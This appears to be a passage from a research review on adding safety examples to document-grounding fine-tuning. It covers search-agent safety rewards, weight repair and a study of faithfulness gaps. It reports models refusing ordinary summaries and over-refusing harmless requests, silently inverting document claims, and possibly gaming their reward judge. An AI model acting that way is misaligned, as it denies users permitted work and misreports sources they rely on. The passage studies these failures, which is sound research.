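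The number of safety examples can also be a misleading measure of how much safety training a model gets. Training programs often average the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch, so long answers count for more. Suppose a developer adds 100 refusals of 30 tokens each to 9,900 grounding examples. If the grounding answers average 3 tokens, the refusals make up about 9% of the answer tokens. If they average 300 tokens, as they might with quoted reasoning, the refusals make up about 0.1%.

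The DataRx results offer some support for this concern. One of the seven tasks is translating English paragraphs into Chinese, which resembles grounding tuning because the answer must follow a supplied text. Adding random Aegis examples barely changed the harmful-response rates on this task, from 13.96% to 12.03% for Llama-3-8B and from 16.89% to 16.99% for Qwen2.5-7B. On WinoGrande, where the answers are very short, the same share of safety data cut Llama's rate from 16.47% to 1.75%. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen's rate on a coding task with long answers fell from 20.67% to 3.19%.

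### Rewarding both safety and correct answers

Zhan and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model can learn to answer from retrieved documents and keep its refusals. They found that training search agents for accuracy alone usually made them more harmful, so they developed SafeSearch, which adds safety data to the training. They combined the 79,168 trivia questions with 12,204 harmful requests from WildTeaming's training set, so about 13% of the mixture was safety data.

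The trivia questions keep the exact-match reward. For a harmful request, GPT-OSS-20B judges the final response. An unsafe response scores −1.5, and a safe one scores from 1 to 4 depending on how much legitimate help it gives, such as a safer alternative or general legal information. The judge also scores each search query, giving

$$r_{\text{safety}} = \lambda_s\Big[s_{\text{final}} + \lambda_q \sum_{t=1}^{K} \eta^{\,t-1}\, v(q_t)\Big]$$

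Here s_final is the score for the response, and v(q_t) is 1 if the t-th query is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. At most K = 3 queries count, and η = 0.9 gives later ones less weight. In the PPO version, λ_s is 0.5 and λ_q is 0.01. The penalty is therefore 0.75 for an unsafe response and at most 0.0175 for an unsafe query, but the model receives the query penalty as soon as it finishes writing the query.

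The table gives results for the 7B model trained with PPO. Helpfulness is the average score of the safe responses on RRB, and the last two columns show exact-match accuracy.

| Version | Harm, RRB | Harm, StrongREJECT | Harm, WildTeaming | Helpfulness | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.55 | 54.9% | 38.3% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.69 | 54.9% | 39.8% |
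| Without query scores | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.42 | 54.7% | 37.7% |
| Without helpfulness scores | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.81 | 54.5% | 38.5% |
| Without either | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.84 | 54.6% | 37.0% |

SafeSearch reduced harmful answers by more than 90% on all three sets, and its accuracy was close to that of the agent trained only to answer correctly. On Bamboogle, a small set of hard questions from outside the training data, SafeSearch scored 40.8% and the other agent scored 38.7%.

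The query scores matter mainly when the reward also favours helpfulness. Removing them alone raised the harm rate on RRB from 2.2% to 8.9%. Removing the helpfulness reward as well kept harm low, but the agent mostly refused without offering anything useful and searched in response to only 1.4% of the StrongREJECT requests. Rewarding helpfulness encourages the model to search and say more, which creates more opportunities for harm, and the query scores steer those searches towards safe material. Zhan and colleagues also varied λ_q and found that every positive value they tried gave lower average harm than zero, so the effect is unlikely to depend on one particular value, even though the penalty is small.

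Results for the 3B model were weaker. Harm fell from 51.4% to 14.3% on RRB and from 63.5% to 15.0% on StrongREJECT. On WildTeaming it fell only from 88.6% to 48.9%, even though the training requests came from the same collection. HotpotQA accuracy fell slightly, from 34.7% to 33.4%.

The improvement may be overstated because the same judge, GPT-OSS-20B, supplied the rewards during training and the labels in the tests, so the agent may partly have learned to satisfy that model. Over-refusal is also hard to assess from these results. The agent clearly didn't refuse ordinary trivia questions, since a refusal would have counted as a wrong answer, but such questions rarely sound dangerous, so they don't show whether it would refuse harmless questions that do.

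SafeSearch shows that a search agent trained with safety rewards can still answer correctly, but it did not test whether those answers were faithful to the retrieved documents. Exact-match accuracy scores an agent that remembers the right answer the same as one that reads it in a passage, and no test passage contradicted what the model knew.

### Repairing the weights

A developer can also change the weights after fine-tuning instead of changing the training data. SafeMERGE, by Djuhera and colleagues, compares each layer's update with a direction associated with safety. If an update is too far from that direction, the method merges the layer with the corresponding layer of a safer model. It leaves the other layers unchanged. In their tests on GSM8K and PubMedQA, this reduced harmful responses with little loss of accuracy. PubMedQA pairs questions with abstracts, so it could count as document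 data, but the training prompts may not have included the abstracts.

Another option would be to restore the original model's refusal direction in the tuned model, because refusals depend heavily on that one direction in the activations. This could cause over-refusal, since *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that adding the direction makes models refuse even harmless requests.

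Weight repair doesn't require writing harmful questions about documents, and a developer can apply it to a model that someone else has already tuned. But it gives the developer less control than mixing safety examples into the training data. Mixed data can include a dangerous question and a legitimate one about the same security bulletin, with a different response to each, whereas correcting a layer affects how the model handles both.

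SafeLoRA is the clearest case of a repair tried on models trained with documents. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied it to models fine-tuned on BoolQ questions with their passages, and it reversed a little over half of the rise in Llama-3.2-1B's harmful-response rate. They tested harmful requests without passages, so the result doesn't show whether the repaired model would refuse when a document contains the answer.

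## What safety examples cost in faithfulness to the documents

Safety examples teach a model to treat some content as dangerous, but a document assistant often has to report such content. Suppose a health worker who collects misleading leaflets asks an assistant to summarise one that tells parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. The health worker needs to know that the leaflet gives this dangerous advice. An assistant that replies "the leaflet recommends sleeping on the back" has misreported the document. If safety data mixing encourages such errors, a developer could keep the model's refusals but lose some of the faithfulness that grounding tuning was meant to provide.

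### Pairs of documents that differ in one claim

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues built 940 pairs of documents to measure this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026). The documents average 264 words, and each presents one claim as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study. The confirming version contains a claim that models normally accept, such as that babies should sleep on their backs. The opposing version makes the contrary claim in otherwise identical wording. The models summarised each document in one sentence.

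Of the 940 pairs, 386 concern safety topics, 248 concern facts and mathematics, and 306 concern contested questions on which a model should have no settled view. Of the safety pairs, 282 are about stereotypes of social groups and 104 are about false health or science claims.

A language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, judged the summaries. It counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate note that the claim may be wrong. Failures included weakening the claim, inserting words such as "debunked", adding a correction, treating the document as fiction, and refusing. The worst failure is silent inversion, reporting the opposite of the claim with no sign of the change.

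The main measure is the FaithGap:

$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}(\text{confirming}) - \text{FaithRate}(\text{opposing})$$

where FaithRate is the share of faithful summaries. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, summarised 913 of the 940 confirming documents faithfully (97.1%) and 845 of the opposing ones (89.9%), so its FaithGap is 7.2 points. In 89 pairs only the confirming summary was faithful, and in 21 pairs only the opposing one was. The difference between those counts, 68, is also 7.2% of 940. A gap of zero would mean that the model reports a claim equally well whether or not it conflicts with its training.

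### Larger gaps in larger models

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints from eight model families. Every checkpoint had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. The table lists six of the checkpoints, including versions of Tulu 3, an open model family whose developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints.

| Model | Faithful, confirming | Faithful, opposing | FaithGap | FaithGap, safety topics |
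|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised tuning without safety data | 94.5% | 90.7% | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 44.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after DPO | 96.7% | 65.5% | 31.2 | 63.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 58.0 |

These models can summarise the documents, since they were nearly always faithful to the confirming versions. The gap was usually larger in the bigger model of a family, and it was close to zero on contested questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's readiness to adopt false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's trivia test is therefore weak evidence of how it handles a document on a sensitive subject.

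Models with similar gaps can fail in different ways. On the opposing safety documents, Tulu 3 70B silently inverted 46.9% of the claims after DPO, up from 6.2% after supervised tuning. Claude Sonnet inverted 1.3% and refused to summarise 46.6%. The FaithGap counts both as failures, but a user can see a refusal and open the document, whereas an inverted summary misinforms someone who has no reason to check. Refusals account for 19.4 of the 33.3 percentage points by which Claude falls short of full faithfulness on opposing documents.

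Claude's gap also comes mainly from claims about social groups. It reported only 25.2% of these faithfully, compared with 87.5% of the false health and science claims. The same model would therefore be much more faithful for a hospital than for a publisher that monitors hate speech.

Asking for reasoning before the summary often made the problem worse. Llama-3.1-70B's gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points, and Claude's faithfulness on opposing documents fell to 10.3%. Claude usually argued in its reasoning that the document was misinformation and gave that as grounds for not reporting it. Grounding methods such as RAFT also train a model to reason before it answers, but RAFT's reasoning quotes the source, which could improve faithfulness instead.

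### How far the measurements reach

All the labels come from one judge. Five people labelled 100 of the summaries, and their majority agreed with the judge on whether each one was faithful. That is reassuring, but the sample was small and came from one model. The judge's instructions also list "according to the document" among the phrases that weaken a claim. A document assistant may use that phrase in every answer, which could make its absolute faithfulness rate look too low. The FaithGap would be less affected if the assistant used the phrase equally often for both versions.

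The template documents were designed to look credible, which probably makes the failures more extreme than they would be in ordinary use. Zahraei and colleagues also gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When summarising directly, the models were unfaithful to between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts. Silent inversion almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses, and in most failures the models weakened the claim instead. The posts have no confirming versions to compare against, so some of that weakening may be how the models normally summarise informal text.

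Most of the experiments use summarisation, but one variation is closer to a document assistant. The model receives the same template document, a question about what the study concludes on a topic, and an instruction to report only what the document says. The average gap on safety topics across 19 open checkpoints was 30.6 points. Models varied greatly, with overall gaps of 39.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.3 for Gemma-3-12B. No experiment used several retrieved passages, a conversation or a search tool.

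### Post-training with and without safety data

To find out how much of the gap comes from safety examples, Zahraei and colleagues reran the Tulu 3 training process from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, once on the full data and once on data without safety content. For the second run, they used a language model to label every training response and kept only those labelled with high confidence as containing no refusals, warnings, moral reasoning or similar caution. They then repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the original amount of data.

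The safety score in the table is an average over several safety tests, and the last three columns are FaithGaps in points.

| Training | Safety score | Capability score | Gap, safety topics | Gap, facts and mathematics | Gap, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, full data | 88.2 | 67.4 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Supervised, no safety data | 49.6 | 59.5 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| DPO, full data | 80.1 | 64.3 | 40.4 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
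| DPO, no safety data | 48.4 | 59.1 | 32.9 | 25.0 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data nearly halved the safety score after supervised tuning and cut it by about 32 points after DPO. The gap on safety topics shrank by only 2.2 points after supervised tuning and 7.5 points after DPO, or about 8 and 29 of the 386 document pairs. The gap on facts and mathematics grew after DPO.

Safety training seems to play a smaller role in unfaithfulness on safety topics than Zahraei and colleagues suggest when they call it a primary driver. Between 81% and 87% of the gap on those topics remained without the safety data, and that remainder must come from something else in the training or from the pretrained model. One possible source is the filter, which deliberately kept responses that correct a user's facts, so the filtered data could still have taught the model to correct a document. The DPO stage also more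 than doubled the overall gap without any safety data, from 8.7 to 20.2 points. The study doesn't report how much these figures vary between training runs, and a change of 2.2 points could be due to chance.

Two versions of Tulu 3 8B released by its developers allow a rough check on supervised tuning. The gap on safety topics was 10.8 points for the version trained with safety data and 8.5 for the version trained without it, almost the same difference as in the controlled experiment. When the models reasoned first, the gaps were 34.0 and 15.6 points. Safety examples may therefore reduce faithfulness much more in a model that writes out its reasoning than in one that answers directly.

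Safety data mixing is a much smaller intervention than this, and the chat model already has a gap from its earlier training. The grounding examples in the same mixture train the model to report what the passage says, which could offset some of the loss in faithfulness. Nobody appears to have measured the FaithGap before and after adding safety examples to grounding data, so the supervised result, a loss of about two points for a gain of nearly 39 points in safety score, is only a rough guide.

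### Rebuilding the preference pairs

Zahraei and colleagues suspect that DPO widens the gap because its preference pairs penalise faithful summaries of objectionable documents. Their test gives this limited support. The Tulu 3 developers' reward model scored the faithful response higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics, compared with 97.4% on contested questions. Its scores still favoured faithful responses on safety topics, except on health misinformation, where the faithful response scored higher in exactly half of pairs.

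They then took the released Tulu 3 8B model from after supervised tuning and ran DPO on 1,119 new pairs, in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of an opposing document and the rejected one was unfaithful. The method resembles Context-DPO, applied to sensitive claims. They compared the result with the released model after its normal DPO stage.

| Tulu 3 8B, no system prompt | Faithful, confirming | Faithful, opposing | FaithGap |
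|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised tuning | 94.7% | 88.4% | 6.3 |
| After normal DPO | 95.7% | 74.1% | 21.6 |
| After DPO on the new pairs | 97.4% | 86.7% | 10.7 |

The new pairs halved the gap left by normal DPO, from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Nearly all the improvement came from safety topics, where the share of faithful summaries of opposing documents rose from 55.2% to 85.0%. But before any DPO, the supervised model was slightly more faithful to opposing documents than the model retrained on the new pairs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from skipping the usual preference data rather than from the new pairs. Zahraei and colleagues do not state whether the new pairs used documents from outside the 940 in the test, so it is unclear how well the result would carry over to other documents.

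They did not measure refusals or run any other safety or capability tests on the retrained model, and they acknowledge that they can't say what it lost in exchange for the gain. The usual preference data help teach a model to refuse, and 1,119 pairs about summaries would not replace that training. The experiment shows that training can change how a model reports sensitive documents, but not that a model can report them faithfully while keeping its refusals.

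A second repair changes a model's activations while it runs. Zahraei and colleagues found a direction in Gemma-3-27B's activations that separates the opposing documents from the confirming ones. Shifting the activations along it raised faithfulness on 100 test cases from 76% to 93%, but again they report no test of refusals.

### Reporting a claim and advising someone to act on it

Zahraei and colleagues limit their argument to requests for what a source says, such as a summary. They accept that a model should intervene when someone asks for advice, as in "should I drink bleach?". A safety example for a document assistant should therefore depend on both what the user asks and what the document contains. The table applies this to the baby leaflet and the security bulletin about hotel locks.

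| Request | Document | Suitable target answer |
|---|---|---|
| What sleeping position does the leaflet recommend? | Leaflet that recommends the stomach | On the stomach, with a separate note that this contradicts medical advice |
| How should I put my baby down to sleep? | The same leaflet | On the back, with an open statement that the leaflet recommends the opposite |
| List the steps for opening the lock. | Security bulletin that describes the flaw | Depends on who uses the assistant; if it withholds the steps, it should say so |

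A model trained only on the second kind of example could learn to correct every leaflet. The first kind teaches it that it may report a false claim, and the note warns readers who might act on that claim.

Developers often instruct a document assistant to add nothing of its own, which can stop it from adding disclaimers. Zahraei and colleagues told 15 models to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge, opinion or judgment. GPT-4o's faithfulness on opposing documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, but Gemma-3-12B's fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. Gemma had often reported a prejudiced claim and then added a separate disclaimer, which the instruction forbade. An instruction to report the document's claim first, with a clearly marked note allowed afterwards, would avoid this conflict.

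The distinction between reporting and advising doesn't settle the third request, because someone who wants to break into a room can use the steps either way. Zahraei and colleagues say they do not want models to pass on harmful instructions, and the claims they print from their data set are false or prejudiced statements, not methods. Their results are therefore weak evidence about documents that contain dangerous procedures, which are the ones that make retrieval risky in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests.

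Researchers also disagree about whether a model should carry out harmless tasks on harmful text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) points out that most safety evaluations test only whether a model refuses openly harmful requests, and it treats harmful content in harmless tasks as a separate safety risk. By that standard, a faithful summary of a hateful document could count as a failure. A developer has to choose a standard before writing the safety examples, because the choice can determine whether an answer is a correct training target.

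### Reasons instead of refusal phrases

The wording of safety examples may also affect how often a model refuses to work with sensitive documents. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split safety responses into a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason for refusing. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the safety responses between versions. One version contained only reasons. In another, the reason named the requested action, for instance "counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior is illegal".

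The table shows the share of requests that the models answered. The harmful requests come from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and the harmless ones, which only sound dangerous, come from XSTest and OKTest.

| Model and safety responses | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, phrase and reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
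| Llama-3.1-8B, reason naming the action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B, phrase and reason | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B, reason only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B, reason naming the action | 6% | 8% | 83% | 85% |

Removing the phrase greatly reduced over-refusal, but the models answered harmful requests slightly more often. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, models trained on reasons alone answered about as many prompts as models trained on both the phrase and the reasons (20% against 21% for Llama, and 15% against 16% for Mistral).

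A fixed opening seems to cause much of the over-refusal even when it contains no refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest requests, down from 71%. In another test, they added the refusal phrase only to responses to requests containing a particular word. When that word was "money", the model answered 36% of harmless questions about money, down from 60%. A developer whose safety examples all involve locks and all begin the same way could likewise end up with an assistant that refuses ordinary questions about locks.

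This might reduce how often a model refuses to summarise sensitive documents, which is Claude Sonnet's main failure on safety topics. But Kim and Kim did not test faithfulness to documents, and they started from models without chat training, so their examples taught refusal from scratch. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that, for models that reason at length, training on direct refusals generally made them safer than training on SafeChain, a set of safety examples with longer reasoning, but seriously reduced their reasoning ability.

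Safety examples that give reasons could also make a model report documents less faithfully. A response that explains why something is illegal or dangerous passes judgment on the content, and a model trained on many such responses might insert judgments into its summaries. The judge in the FaithGap experiments would mark a summary as unfaithful if it called the source's claim "unfounded" or corrected it. A developer who switches to examples with reasons would therefore need to test the model on ordinary questions about sensitive documents, and record whether each unfaithful answer refuses, corrects the source or inverts it.
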